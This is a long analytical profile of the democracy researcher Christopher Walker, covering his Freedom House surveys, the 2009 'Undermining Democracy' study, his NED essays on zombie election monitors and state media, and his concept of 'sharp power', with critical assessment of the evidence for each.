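# Christopher Walker: from Freedom House to the National Endowment for Democracy and CEPA

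## Education, early posts and Freedom House, to 2012

Christopher Walker is an American analyst of authoritarian governments and of the ways they gain influence outside their own borders. Nearly all of his known career has been in organisations that study or promote democracy and independent media:

- 1995–99: program manager at the European Journalism Network
- 2001–03: senior associate at the EastWest Institute, a think tank in New York
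- until 2012: Freedom House, as director of studies and then, from 2011, as vice president for strategy and analysis
- 2012–25: the National Endowment for Democracy (NED), first as head of its research centre and from 2016 as a vice president
- since July 2025: vice president of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank on US-European relations

CEPA (2025) announced on 22 July 2025 that Walker had joined it, so the many online biographies that still list his NED post as current are out of date.

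Freedom House is a US organisation that rates political rights, civil liberties and media freedom around the world. NED is a private US foundation, funded mostly by Congress, that makes grants to support democracy abroad. Two terms from international relations recur in Walker's work. Hard power is influence by military force or economic pressure. Soft power, a term from the political scientist Joseph Nye, is influence by attraction and persuasion. The biggest project of Walker's Freedom House years used the phrase "soft power" freely, though he later argued that it is the wrong name for what Russia and China do abroad.

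### Education and early posts

Walker earned a BA at Binghamton University and then an MA at Columbia's School of International and Public Affairs. His biographies agree on the degrees but give no years or subjects. The Asan Institute, a South Korean think tank whose conference he attended, gives the fullest dates for his early jobs, but these have gaps, and no source accounts for 1999 to 2001, between the European Journalism Network and the EastWest Institute. SourceWatch's wiki entry *Christopher Walker* lists him as a director of Transitions Online, a magazine on the post-communist countries, since at least 2000, but that was more likely a board seat than a job. According to an old Freedom House biography quoted in the same entry, he speaks German and Czech.

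His start date at Freedom House is missing too. The EastWest post ended in 2003, so he probably arrived that year or later, and he was director of studies by the beginning of 2009. He also taught international affairs as an adjunct at New York University, but no biography gives the dates. CEPA's *Christopher Walker*, his current official biography, omits the two jobs before Freedom House.

### The surveys

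As director of studies, Walker worked with the executive director and the director of research to run the team behind Freedom House's four regular surveys. *Freedom in the World* rates political rights and civil liberties, *Freedom of the Press* covers the media, *Nations in Transit* covers the former communist countries of Europe and Eurasia, and *Countries at the Crossroads*, which Walker co-edited, examines how countries are governed. According to SourceWatch, he was also responsible for special studies and opinion articles in the press. His responsibilities stayed similar when he became vice president in 2011. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Christopher Walker is New Vice President for Studies and Analysis* (2016) describes the job as setting overall strategy for the analytical projects on democratic development and media freedom.

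*Freedom in the World* is the best known of the surveys. The 2009 edition rated 193 countries and 16 territories as Free, Partly Free or Not Free. According to TIME's *Freedom In the World 2009 Report*, Free countries have political competition, civil liberties and independent media; Partly Free countries have limited rights and often corruption or strife; and Not Free countries lack basic rights. Each edition covers a single calendar year, so the 2010 ratings are based on events from 1 January to 31 December 2009.

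In those years, analysts working with Freedom House's academic advisers for each region gave a country 0 to 4 points on each of ten questions about political rights and fifteen about civil liberties. They converted the two totals into two ratings, each from 1 (most free) to 7 (least free), and averaged them. An average of 2.5 or lower made a country Free, 3 to 5 made it Partly Free, and 5.5 or higher made it Not Free. The ratings were therefore based on combined expert judgements, and the Partly Free label included both flawed democracies and governments that held elections mainly for show.

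Walker's public comments in this period were mostly about the former Soviet Union. He and Arch Puddington, Freedom House's director of research, were the 2009 edition's principal authors. They told RFE/RL (Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, a broadcaster that Congress funds) that the former Soviet states outside the Baltics were the only region in steady decline since 2001. Walker described a "monopolization of power" across most of these countries. The price of oil had just collapsed, and he cited one school of thought that windfall revenue had let the governments of Russia, Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan put off reforms in education and social policy, and that their margin for error was shrinking now that the windfall was gone. He saw "potential looming crises in any number of countries in the region".

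*Nations in Transit* also found a decline that year, with 18 of the 29 countries it covered going backwards in 2008, according to *Freedom House*, a notice from KHPG, a human rights group in Kharkiv.

A year later, Kyrgyzstan had dropped from Partly Free to Not Free, leaving every country in Central Asia in the bottom category. Walker called it "a sour disappointment". He told RFE/RL that he saw no sign that President Dmitry Medvedev had changed the system Vladimir Putin built in Russia. He doubted that Kazakhstan was fit to chair the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe (OSCE), which monitors elections, because Kazakhstan had put pressure on journalists and jailed the rights activist Yevgeny Zhovtis. Ukraine was his main example of durability because, he said, its elections since 2004 had been competitive and its media fairly open.

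As a forecast, this has a mixed record. An uprising toppled Kyrgyzstan's president in April 2010, but the country has little oil, and the governments of the three oil producers Walker had singled out all survived the slump.

### "Undermining Democracy", June 2009

Between those two surveys, Freedom House published a more ambitious study, *Undermining Democracy: 21st Century Authoritarians* (2009). The surveys rate what governments do to their own citizens, while *Undermining Democracy* also examined what five governments were doing to democracy in other countries.

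Freedom House produced it with RFE/RL and Radio Free Asia after what the three call an 18-month strategic research effort, and they released it on 4 June 2009, twenty years after the Tiananmen Square killings. The two broadcasters have a stake in the subject, because the US government funds them and several of the governments in the study obstruct them. The overview gives a full page to this obstruction, which the broadcasters know first hand: 20 Russian stations that rebroadcast RFE/RL had closed since 2005, most of them under political pressure, and China was jamming Radio Free Asia with opera and funeral gongs.

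Walker was general editor. Joshua Kurlantzick and Perry Link wrote the chapter on China, Abbas Milani the one on Iran, Rashed Rahman Pakistan, Daniel Kimmage Russia and Javier Corrales Venezuela. The UN refugee agency's document library therefore lists the work under Corrales, Kimmage and colleagues (2009) and does not mention Walker. The twelve-page overview, which contains the general argument and the five findings, is unsigned. Walker may well have written some or all of it, since general editors often do, but the publication does not credit him with it, and the three sponsors take responsibility for the contents. RFE/RL's *21st Century Authoritarianism in Practice* (2009) records that he moderated the panel of country authors at the launch. Marc Plattner, whom Walker succeeded as a vice president at NED seven years later, is thanked in the acknowledgements.

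The sponsors chose China, Iran, Pakistan, Russia and Venezuela for their geopolitical importance and their ties to wider economic, political and security networks. They also stressed how different the five are, with a clerical regime, a one-party state and a country led by an elected strongman among them, presumably because a common pattern is more striking in a varied group.

#### The five findings

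The overview's first finding, "Democracy Redefined", is that these governments keep the word "democracy" but change its meaning. Hu Jintao's report to the Chinese Communist Party's 17th congress used "democracy" and "democratic" about 60 times. In Russia, the Putin aide Vladislav Surkov promoted the phrase "sovereign democracy" in 2006, which implied that Russia could define democracy as it pleased. State television spread the new meaning at home, and new foreign-language channels carried the governments' message abroad. Russia had reportedly put about $100 million into the channel Russia Today by May 2008, and according to press reports in early 2009, China was setting aside $6 billion to $10 billion for media expansion.

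The overview describes governments that not only blocked websites but also recruited loyal commentators (the "Fifty Cent Party" in China and the "Brigades" in Russia) to swamp or derail unwelcome online discussions. This was a good observation in 2009, when many people still assumed that the internet would open closed societies more or less by itself. The China chapter is less gloomy. Kurlantzick and Link cite an estimate of 30,000 or more internet police but still call the internet the "closest thing to a bright spot", because the party had so far failed to tame it.

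On foreign aid, the overview argues that money without conditions tilts poor countries towards corrupt and less accountable rule. Democratic donors and international lenders usually attach human rights clauses and financial safeguards to their aid, but a government that can borrow from Beijing or get cheap oil from Caracas can avoid them. The overview highlights a World Bank estimate that China had become the largest lender to Africa. Corrales cites a tally of $43 billion in Venezuelan commitments abroad since 1999, of which perhaps $17 billion counted as aid or social investment, and says that President Hugo Chávez was in effect "exporting corruption". Some of the other numbers need care. For example, the China chapter compares $600 million in Chinese pledges to Cambodia with $55 million from the United States, but the Chinese figure is a total and the American one is annual.

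The regimes also worked against international organisations that have rules about democracy and human rights. Russia pressed the OSCE to shift from election monitoring towards economic and security matters, and restricted its observers so heavily that the OSCE's monitoring office cancelled its missions for Russia's December 2007 and March 2008 elections. Chávez repeatedly threatened to leave the Organization of American States, and Corrales thinks the threat alone made the other delegates defer to him. The governments also built their own bodies, such as the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, in which Russia, China and four Central Asian states treat human rights as each member's internal affair.

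The last finding, on education, is the weakest. Russian textbooks introduced at the Kremlin's direction depicted Stalin as one of the country's greatest leaders and the Great Terror as a product of its times. Chinese textbooks taught that foreign talk of human rights was a device to keep China down. The overview concludes from this that the regimes are "inculcating in the next generation attitudes of hostility toward democracy". But textbooks are poor evidence of what pupils come to believe. In the Iran chapter, Milani finds young Iranians secular in their values, adept online and strikingly global in outlook, despite thirty years of Islamic Republic schooling.

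#### Political control without total control

The most durable idea in the overview is that the new authoritarians need political control, whereas Soviet and Maoist rulers tried to control nearly everything. According to the overview, the newer rulers recognised that absolute control over information and the economy is "neither possible nor necessary". Anyone who accepts the ruling group's supremacy and complies with its demands can make money, travel, and run a business or a newspaper. A person's freedom then depends on relations with the leadership and hardly at all on the law.

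Chinese newspapers and websites, for example, operate as businesses that compete for audiences and earn most of their revenue from advertising. They must also follow party directives on which topics to stress or suppress, and they employ their own censors to make sure they comply. Editors who sell copies while staying within the limits get promoted, while those who stray risk a stalled career or worse. Internet companies can lose their licences. The state has in effect outsourced much of its censorship to firms with a commercial reason to do it well, with the police held in reserve.

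Kurlantzick and Link explain why most people barely feel this. Under Mao, people could speak safely only within certain bounds. By 2009 they could discuss anything except a list of topics such as the 1989 massacre, Tibetan autonomy and corruption among top leaders. The list is short enough that most people avoid those topics. People who raise them first get a verbal warning, then face harassment and surveillance, then lose their jobs, and a few end up in labour camps or prison. Kimmage describes a similar approach in Russia, where the Kremlin concentrated on national television, which reaches most voters, and let critics carry on at the margins, on blogs and on the radio station Ekho Moskvy.

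Venezuela fits this pattern less well. Corrales argues that Chávez kept control by promoting disorder. In his account, the state did little about crime, thugs attacked opponents, government-backed labour groups disrupted businesses, and the fear discouraged people from organising. This is still political control without total control, but it works by neglect, whereas China's government maintains order.

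The overview adds that such systems are "inherently unstable", because without fair elections, a free press or independent courts, small problems grow into crises. An early test came on 12 June 2009, eight days after publication, when Iran held a presidential election whose disputed result brought enormous crowds into the streets. Milani's chapter had described growing public discontent and a reorganisation of the Revolutionary Guards to deal with unrest at home. He was right on both counts, and the regime put the protests down. Freedom House kept the broader thesis after Walker left. In *Breaking Down Democracy*, Puddington (2017) argued that modern authoritarianism had succeeded where totalitarian systems failed because of its new strategies of repression.

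#### "Soft-power methods"

The overview says that the five regimes use "soft-power methods" abroad, "particularly through billions of dollars in no-strings-attached development aid". This is a mistake, or at least a stretch, on Nye's definition, because soft power is supposed to work by attraction and aid works by payment. Kurlantzick and Link note in the China chapter that Nye meant the appeal of a country's values, whereas Chinese officials stretched the term to cover almost anything outside the military sphere, including aid and investment, which Nye regarded as coercive. The overview therefore adopted Beijing's usage without comment. The launch announcement on RFE/RL's site likewise described the five as "increasingly employing their own brand of soft power". Walker rejected this vocabulary eight years later.

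#### The choice of countries

The list of "21st century authoritarians" looks a little odd beside Freedom House's own ratings. China, Russia and Iran were rated Not Free, but Pakistan and Venezuela were Partly Free. Pakistan had only just moved up to that category, in the survey Walker and Puddington published a few months earlier, after elections replaced a military-dominated government with a civilian one. The overview acknowledges the ratings and calls the two countries "semi-authoritarian".

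This matters little in the case of Venezuela. Corrales describes a government that still held elections but had disabled the checks on its power, and Chávez had won a referendum in February 2009 to abolish term limits. Some of the best evidence for the findings on aid and international organisations also comes from Venezuela.

Pakistan is a much worse fit for the list. The announcement on RFE/RL's site opens with the claim that all five states are "actively undermining democracy within their borders and abroad", but a few lines later it says that Pakistan "does not actively promote anti-democratic measures". Pakistan was included because its central government was weak and enabled extremism, particularly in Afghanistan, which is a serious problem but a different one. The overview's Pakistani evidence on the internet concerns the Taliban, who were fighting the state. Its evidence on education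 concerns the madrassas (religious schools), but according to Rahman's chapter, Saudi donations largely funded the boom in these schools. Saudi Arabia, a US partner and more authoritarian than Pakistan, is not among the five. A list of countries chosen for geopolitical importance can show what some important governments do, but it can't establish much about modern authoritarian rule in general, and this one would have been more coherent without Pakistan.

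#### Reception

The most substantial criticism came at the launch on Capitol Hill. James Traub of the *New York Times Magazine* said that the dangers were overstated and that the backlash against democracy was less unified and coordinated than the study suggested, according to RFE/RL's *Experts Debate Modern Authoritarians*. Robert Kagan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace replied that autocracies "do not exist in isolation from each other" and were cooperating and spending money while the democracies did nothing. Peter Beinart of the Council on Foreign Relations, more concerned with the remedy, warned against relying on coercion and thought democracies' strongest weapon was their own example.

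The country chapters give Traub a fair amount of support. Kimmage calls Russia's success abroad "spotty" and sees the country as much a follower as a leader of the anti-democratic trend. Corrales reports that few Latin American governments had joined Chávez in antagonising Washington and that China had declined to become his ally against it. Iran had tried and failed to join the Shanghai Cooperation Organization. Kurlantzick and Link consider the China model a definite threat to democratic values but "no juggernaut". Kagan could point to real cooperation, such as Russia and China protecting Iran at the UN Security Council, but the specialists generally made more modest claims than the volume's overview.

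Press coverage mostly repeated the findings. Lowther (2009), in *CHINA*, a story for the *Taipei Times*, led with the charge of an "organized, sophisticated and well-resourced" Chinese campaign, and Foreign Policy Blogs' *Exporting Authoritarianism* (2009) repeated the slogan "Authoritarianism 2.0". *Undermining Democracy* (2010), a hostile post published that February on a small blog called Anti-Democracy Agenda, described the three sponsors as US-funded advocacy bodies and accused them of the same one-sidedness they found in authoritarian media. The funding point is fair for the two broadcasters, which disclose it on the last page. The charge of one-sidedness would be stronger if the post, which consists mainly of long quotations, disputed any particular fact.

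## The National Endowment for Democracy, 2012 to 2017

Walker left Freedom House in July 2012, according to the Asan Institute, to become executive director of NED's research centre, the International Forum for Democratic Studies. In February 2016 he became NED's vice president for studies and analysis and continued to oversee the Forum. His predecessor, Marc Plattner, had joined NED in 1984, a year after its founding, and stayed on part-time to co-edit the *Journal of Democracy*.

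Freedom House, where Walker had run studies, is best known for that work, while NED mainly makes grants. Its *Annual Report 2012* records about $116 million in grants for that fiscal year and roughly $2.2 million for the Forum, half of which went on fellowships.

### The Forum and the Journal of Democracy

NED set up the Forum in April 1994. As vice president, Walker was responsible for the Forum's own research and conferences and for several other programmes:

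- The *Journal of Democracy* is a quarterly that Plattner and Larry Diamond, a political sociologist at Stanford, founded in 1990. It publishes scholars but edits them for general readers, and many university courses assign it.
- The Reagan-Fascell fellowships bring activists, journalists and scholars to Washington, usually for five months, to research and write.
- The Network of Democracy Research Institutes had 81 member think tanks and university centres at the end of 2012. The Forum circulates their work.
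- The Center for International Media Assistance studies how donors can best support independent media. It was separate from the Forum in 2012, but Walker's later NED profile includes it in his department.

Diamond had been the Forum's co-director, and by 2012 he and Plattner co-chaired its Research Council, a large group of mostly outside scholars. Its members included Alexander Cooley and Robert Orttung, who both soon wrote with Walker, and two people from his Freedom House years, Arch Puddington and Javier Corrales.

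According to the annual report, private contributions paid for many of the Forum's activities. But the report's accounts show only about $80,000 of non-federal spending on the Forum that year, under 4 percent of the total, so Congress paid for almost all of Walker's research.

NED wanted its research and its grants to inform each other. According to the annual report, the Forum's task was to support and enhance the grants programme. In NED's announcement of Walker's appointment as vice president, its president, Carl Gershman, praised his ability to link analysts of democracy with activists "on the front lines". In principle, activists tell the researchers what governments are doing to them, and the researchers work out which methods are spreading and warn everyone else. Walker described the first half of this in 2025, saying the Forum had drawn on "NED grantees, future grantees, and other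 experts" for its work on authoritarian governments abroad. It is much harder to tell how often the research changed which grants NED made.

### Zombie election monitors

In 2013, Walker and Cooley, a political scientist at Columbia University, published *Vote of the Living Dead* in Foreign Policy, Walker's first notable essay at NED. They used "zombie monitors" to mean fake monitoring groups that praise obviously flawed elections to drown out the established observers.

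Walker and Cooley described governments that rig a vote, let serious observers in and surround them with friendly ones. The serious observers will probably report the fraud, but keeping them out looks like an admission. The friendly groups have official-sounding names, spend little time on the ground and announce that the vote was fair. State media quote them at length. Voters at home and casual readers abroad then hear that observers disagreed, which is much less damaging to the government than hearing that observers found fraud.

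Their case was Azerbaijan, where President Ilham Aliyev won about 85 percent of the vote on 9 October 2013 and his closest rival won 5.5 percent. According to ESI (2013), a European think tank, 50 organisations sent about 1,300 foreign observers, and 49 of the 50 praised the election. The exception was ODIHR, the OSCE's election monitoring office, which was also the only one with a core team of experts and long-term observers, who had arrived weeks ahead. Its observers watched voting in 1,151 of the 5,273 polling stations and rated the count bad or very bad in 58 percent of those where they observed it.

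The word "zombie" describes only part of what went wrong in Baku. Marin (2013), in *Election monitoring faces credibility crisis*, pointed out that elected European officials who observed the same vote also contradicted ODIHR. They represented real institutions, so their approval was surely worth more to Aliyev than that of an obscure NGO forum. A government that can get such endorsements has less need of fake monitors.

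The essay extended the findings of "Undermining Democracy" (2009), which had described Russia restricting ODIHR so tightly that it cancelled its missions. Azerbaijan, by contrast, admitted ODIHR but outnumbered it. *Zombies Ahead* (Bush, Cottiero and Prather, 2024) quotes Walker and Cooley's definition and reports that the number of such monitors has kept growing, while the number of organisations doing high-quality monitoring has levelled off.

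### State television and its four audiences

Three months after the Azerbaijani vote, Walker and Orttung (2014), in *Breaking the News*, asked why state-run media still mattered in countries where half the population was online. Their answer starts from what they call "effective media control", which applies the 2009 idea of political control without total control to the media. Most authoritarian governments want enough control to project strength and to discredit any alternative before it catches on, and they no longer try to own every outlet.

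Walker and Orttung add an account of whom the control is for, naming four audiences in order of importance to the regime: its own elites, the general public, regular internet users, and the opposition together with independent civil society.

Walker and Orttung put elites first, even though officials and business leaders are the people least likely to believe state television. They argue that these elites stay loyal as long as they expect the ruler to last, whether or not they believe the broadcasts. A ruler who can put any message he likes on every channel shows them that he will last, and also what a smear campaign would look like if they defected. On this view, the content of a broadcast matters less than the power to impose it, which would help explain the widely distributed photographs of Vladimir Putin riding shirtless.

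For the general public, the goal is mostly apathy. In a June 2013 poll by the Levada Center, 88 percent of Russians said they got their news from television, but only 51 percent believed what they saw, down from 79 percent in 2009. Walker and Orttung argue that sceptical viewers can still conclude that protest is risky and pointless, and so behave as if they believed what they saw. They support this partly by analogy with a study of Brazil's military dictatorship. The fall in trust could equally mean that the method was becoming less effective, a possibility they acknowledge.

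Walker and Orttung took a more pessimistic view of the internet than the one in the China chapter of the 2009 study. They saw signs of "negative convergence", in which governments bring online news under the same control as the old media. Several governments also used automated accounts to confuse discussions they could not stop. Walker and Orttung added that the internet's variety is a weakness for an opposition, because many separate complaints about parks, hospitals and corrupt judges don't add up to a case for changing the government.

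The essay also covers elected governments that were borrowing these methods, including those of Turkey and Ukraine. During the huge protests in Istanbul in June 2013, the main Turkish channels showed documentaries about penguins and dolphin training. In Ukraine under Viktor Yanukovych, the government or friendly oligarchs held nearly all national television news. Protesters drove Yanukovych from power in February 2014, a month after the essay appeared. Walker and Orttung had said that the model works best under outright authoritarianism, but Ukraine suggests that controlling television does little to protect a government once elites start to abandon it.

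### "The Hijacking of 'Soft Power'"

In 2014 the Forum began a two-year project on resurgent authoritarianism. Walker brought its results together in *The Hijacking of "Soft Power"*, published in the *Journal of Democracy* in January 2016. He writes that authoritarian states used the access they gained after the Cold War to work against democracy from inside the institutions that had admitted them. According to Walker, Western governments had expected trade and membership in international bodies to gradually make these states more like democracies.

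Some of his best evidence concerns GONGOs, or government-organised non-governmental organisations. He cites a Reuters investigation of the 47 groups from mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau entitled to take part in meetings of the UN Human Rights Council. At least 34 were under the authority of the Chinese government or Communist Party, or were run by a current or retired official. When the council reviewed China's record, such groups photographed activists without permission and filled the hall. At an OSCE meeting in 2013, the US ambassador overheard a supposed NGO representative offer to review complaints about "the new law we have drafted".

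Walker also argues that authoritarian governments learn from one another. In September 2013 China made defamatory posts punishable by up to three years in jail if 5,000 people saw them or 500 reposted them. Less than a year later, Russia required anyone with more than 3,000 daily readers to register and follow the rules for mass media. Walker says the Kremlin "clearly took notice". It may have, but the two rules work differently, and the timing alone is weak evidence that Russia copied China.

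The 2009 overview had used the term "soft power" freely, but Walker now called it "a rather uncomfortable fit" for these efforts because none of them met Joseph Nye's definition. He described what China, Russia and Iran were doing as a "malign mirror image" of soft power. The three countries remained very unpopular in the West despite their spending, and Walker concluded that their main aim was to contain democracy and change international norms, whereas Western observers assumed that channels such as Russia's RT and China's CCTV existed to win hearts and minds.

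This argument works well for GONGOs, because people don't harass activists in Geneva to be liked, and it also works for zombie monitors. It is weaker for CCTV, because a government that wanted admiration but was bad at getting it would have the same poor ratings. Walker himself quotes Xi Jinping calling for new think tanks to strengthen "China's soft power", which suggests that Xi wanted soft power in the ordinary sense.

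A short passage on Western universities, think tanks, and media and technology companies mattered most for Walker's later work. Those with business in China, Russia or the Gulf sometimes began to censor themselves, which Walker called "essentially economic coercion". The 2009 study had concentrated on governments, aid and international bodies, and covered much less about how independent institutions inside democracies give in to pressure. Walker had no name for the whole pattern until he and Jessica Ludwig called it "sharp power" at the end of 2017.

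### *Authoritarianism Goes Global*

Walker's essay became the concluding chapter of *Authoritarianism Goes Global*, the book that he, Diamond and Plattner edited and launched at NED in April 2016. Several other chapters had also appeared first in the *Journal of Democracy*. The three editors wrote the introduction, and others wrote the remaining thirteen chapters.

The first six chapters cover the "Big Five": China, Russia, Iran (which has two chapters), Venezuela and Saudi Arabia. The other eight cover areas in which these governments compete with democracies, including election monitoring, civil society, international broadcasting and the internet. Corrales wrote on Venezuela and Abbas Milani on Iran, as they had in 2009. Saudi Arabia replaced Pakistan, the oddest choice in the earlier study. Plattner told RFE/RL that the five countries shared "a desire to contain the global advance of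 democracy" and were big and rich enough to pursue influence worldwide.

The book argues that authoritarian governments refine methods of repression at home and then use them abroad, while the established democracies fail to respond. It is less clear about whether these governments want to contain democracy or reverse it. In the introduction, as quoted in the National Endowment for Democracy's *New and Serious Challenges to Democracy Emerge as Authoritarianism Goes Global* (2016), the editors warn that the most influential of these regimes are no longer content to contain democracy and "want to roll it back". In the last chapter, however, Walker says their main aim is containment, and Plattner said much the same at the launch.

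The evidence fits containment better. Walker points to nine straight years in which declines in Freedom House's ratings outnumbered gains, but notes that a large share of the declines came in countries already rated Not Free. Those declines show dictatorships becoming harsher rather than overturning democracies elsewhere. The five were also not fully united, since Saudi Arabia was then bombing Yemen partly to check Iran. Walker allows for this by claiming only that they share an interest in stopping democracy's spread.

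The editors had not settled their vocabulary either. The second half of the book is titled "Arenas of 'Soft-Power' Competition". That spring, two months after Walker had explained why "soft power" was the wrong term, he, Plattner and Diamond wrote in a magazine article about the "soft-power arsenals" of authoritarian states.

A reviewer in *International Studies Review* called the book "a solid primer". In Japan, Shingo Eguchi (2019) counted it among the pioneering studies of authoritarianism's global reach.

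### The objection to NED's own role abroad

Many of NED's critics say it does what Walker accuses others of doing, by taking money from one government and spending it on political groups in other countries.

In July 2015, Russia made NED the first foreign group banned under its law on "undesirable" organisations. Prosecutors said NED had used Russian organisations under its control to discredit election results and military service and to organise political action, according to The Moscow Times' *US National Endowment for Democracy Becomes Russia's First Undesirable Organization*. The National Endowment for Democracy (2015) replied that the law's real purpose was to "intimidate and isolate Russian citizens". That was probably true, but the reply did not address the specific charges.

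In a 2024 report, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs made a similar case and stressed that NED had received $315 million from Congress in fiscal year 2023. Chinese state media often quote Allen Weinstein, who helped found NED and said in 1991 that a lot of its work was "done covertly 25 years ago by the CIA". CGTN (2026) quoted the remark again.

The objection also has American supporters, including the journalist Stephen Kinzer on the left. On the right, the Heritage Foundation's *The Undemocratic National Endowment for Democracy Needs Oversight and Reform* argues that NED lacks real independence because the law requires it to consult the State Department before any overseas programme begins. Heritage and the Chinese foreign ministry both quote the same line of the NED Act, on consistency with "the broad concerns of United States national interests". In February 2025 Representative Marjorie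 Taylor Greene went much further and linked NED to support for militants in Syria, a claim NED rejected "categorically and unequivocally".

The National Endowment for Democracy (NED) usually describes itself as publicly funded but independently governed, and not a government agency, as in its *Why NED Matters*. Its president, Damon Wilson, told Congress in 2026 that the founders wanted an institution that could serve long-term US interests outside "the day-to-day machinery of government" (Wilson, 2026).

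That is a fair description of NED, but it doesn't answer the objection. Paying for election monitoring or anti-corruption work in an authoritarian state is a political intervention, no matter who governs the organization paying for it, and Wilson's own account gives it a national purpose. A better defence is that the two kinds of intervention differ. NED works under a public statute, publishes audited accounts, and says it supports free media and fair elections, which let people make choices the United States opposes. A zombie monitor exists to hide what happened in an election. Moscow and Beijing are also poor judges of foreign interference, given what Walker documents.

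Walker could have made this defence in 2016 but didn't. He treats Russian and Chinese complaints about Western-backed "color revolutions" as a pretext for repression, and he criticises the Kremlin for funding friendly groups in the Baltic states without discussing NED's grants in Russia. His remedies included more support for civil society and investigative journalism, both of which NED funds. This doesn't make his evidence wrong, and much of it came from Reuters and other outside reporters. But his employer was a participant in the contest he was writing about, and the essay presents NED only as the sponsor of the research.

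## Sharp power: the idea of 2017, the objections and the replies

In November 2017, Walker and Jessica Ludwig proposed the term "sharp power" in a Foreign Affairs article, *The Meaning of Sharp Power*. They used it for authoritarian influence abroad that works by censorship, manipulation and the capture of independent institutions, a pattern Walker had described in his 2016 "hijacking" essay. The article drew on a report that the Forum published in December. The Economist took up the term in a cover story the same month, and Joseph Nye was writing about it by early January.

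Ludwig was then a research and conferences officer at the Forum and later became a senior program officer at NED. She and Walker kept writing on the subject in *Forget Hearts and Minds* (2018), with their colleague Shanthi Kalathil, and in *The Long Arm of the Strongman*, another Foreign Affairs article. The credit for the idea is probably shared. When the podcast host Justin Kempf asked Walker in April 2026 whether it was his own, Walker talked about what "my colleagues and I" had found, according to the transcript of Democracy Paradox's *Christopher Walker revisits sharp power* (2026). He added that Australia had shaped their thinking, because Chinese investors there were trying to control what people said publicly about China.

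### The 2017 report

Walker and Ludwig wrote the introduction to the National Endowment for Democracy's *Sharp Power*, and outside researchers wrote the country chapters, though people often credit the whole report to Walker and Ludwig. Juan Pablo Cardenal covered Argentina and Peru, Jacek Kucharczyk covered Poland, and Grigorij Mesežnikov and Gabriela Pleschová covered Slovakia. They worked with three think tanks in Buenos Aires, Warsaw and Bratislava that belonged to the Forum's research network.

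The Forum wanted to study young democracies that Freedom House rated Free, in regions where both China and Russia had invested heavily. In each country the researchers listed what the two governments and their surrogates were doing in the media, universities, culture and think tanks. They collected earlier research, interviewed journalists, academics and students, surveyed the themes in the press and on social media, and examined the topics of local institutions' events.

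China mostly worked through local partners. Private newspapers in Argentina carried *China Watch*, a supplement from the state-owned China Daily. During the 2016 Asia-Pacific summit in Lima, the public channel TV Peru showed Chinese state documentaries in prime time. Chinese state media paid for journalists' training trips. In all four countries, the few people who followed China closely tended to concentrate on the economy, so hardly anyone discussed China's political system.

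Russia had less money and a more awkward history in Central Europe. Few people there watched its channels, but Kucharczyk found that Polish websites repeated the stories, so readers who would have distrusted a Russian outlet read them as local news. Russia also varied its message by country. In Slovakia it stressed a shared Slavic identity. That would not have worked in Poland, so Russian-backed initiatives there appealed to traditional values and revived old grievances between Poles and Ukrainians. Walker and Ludwig conclude that China mainly tries to prevent criticism of itself, while Russia tries to bring democracies down to its own level.

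An inventory like this can show how influence works, but it is a poor measure of how much that influence matters. In 2016 the Slovak president, Andrej Kiska, met the Dalai Lama. Shortly afterwards a Confucius Institute, one of the Chinese state's language and culture centres, joined the Chinese embassy in sponsoring an exhibition called "A Chinese Story: Chinese Tibet". This case shows that a language centre can do an embassy's political work, but not whether any Slovak changed their mind about Tibet. Walker and Ludwig partly concede the point, writing that nobody can assess foreign influence in isolation from domestic politics and that Kucharczyk blames Poland's democratic decline mainly on local causes.

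The researchers also made no matching list of what American or German organisations did in the same cities, so the report can't show that authoritarian governments behave differently from democratic ones, which the new term implies. Self-censorship is even harder to document. Kalathil herself asked, "How do you show self-censorship, for example?" at an event described in the Pacific Council's *Democracies Should Fight Sharp Power with Soft Power*. Many of the experts and journalists the researchers consulted did not want to be named, since experts who criticise the Chinese government can lose access to China. Their reluctance is decent evidence of fear, but without names readers can't check what they said.

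Walker and Ludwig recommended that democracies develop more expertise on China and Russia, expose disguised influence, and "inoculate" their societies by supporting independent media and civil society. They also wanted democratic leaders to speak up for democratic ideals, and everyone to stop using "soft power" to describe what the Chinese and Russian governments do. Their most practical suggestion, part of inoculation, was that organisations with Chinese or Russian state partners adopt voluntary standards of conduct.

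### Hard, soft and sharp

Walker gave his fullest definition of sharp power in *What Is "Sharp Power"?*, published in the July 2018 issue of the *Journal of Democracy*. Sharp power differs from hard power, which works whatever its targets think, and from soft power, which works because they go along willingly.

Sharp power, in Walker's words, "typically involves efforts at censorship, or the use of manipulation" to weaken independent institutions. It limits free expression and distorts political debate. The audience gets a narrower or falser picture of the world, often without noticing, because a broadcaster, publisher or university it trusts has changed what it offers. This differs from forcing people to do something or winning them over. The word "sharp" refers to piercing a country's information environment.

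His opening example is the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC). In April 2014 its international arm announced a deal with the Shanghai Media Group that promised unusual access to Chinese audiences. In return, ABC managers had agreed to drop news and current affairs that Beijing disliked from their Mandarin service, so Chinese speakers in Australia lost that coverage too. ABC's own journalists objected, and within a year new executives restored it.

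Walker thinks sharp power succeeds because China and Russia can set up media outlets, campus programmes and businesses inside democracies while keeping their own media and universities closed to comparable influence. He also warns against treating sharp power as the opposite of soft power. A government can use both, and some of China's investment abroad makes the country more attractive.

The essay stretches the term in places, though. Walker includes Cambridge University Press's refusal in 2014 to publish Karen Dawisha's book on corruption under Putin, but the publisher feared libel suits, especially in British courts, and Walker gives no evidence that the Russian state made a threat. He also includes Azerbaijan's "caviar diplomacy", in which members of the Council of Europe's assembly may have taken bribes to soften criticism. Bribery does corrupt an institution, but it can be described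 without a new term.

### Confucius Institutes and the Braga conference

China launched the Confucius Institutes in 2004, and by 2018 there were more than 500, including over a hundred in the United States. Many people want what they offer. Kempf told Walker that he might have signed his children up for a summer language camp at the institute near his home in Indianapolis.

Chinese officials compare Confucius Institutes to France's Alliance Française and Germany's Goethe-Institut, which also receive government money. Walker stresses that the French and German centres are nearly always separate from local universities, while a Confucius Institute is part of its host university. Hanban, the Chinese government office that ran the network, supplied teachers and some of the money, and the contracts were usually confidential.

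This arrangement creates leverage even if nobody makes a threat. According to an article in The Asan Forum, a policy journal, Hanban could approve or refuse each institute's annual project budget, so local partners had a reason to censor themselves. An administrator thinking of inviting the Dalai Lama can see without being told that the university might lose its language teachers, grants or Chinese students. The safest course is to invite someone else, and outsiders would never learn that the Dalai Lama had been considered.

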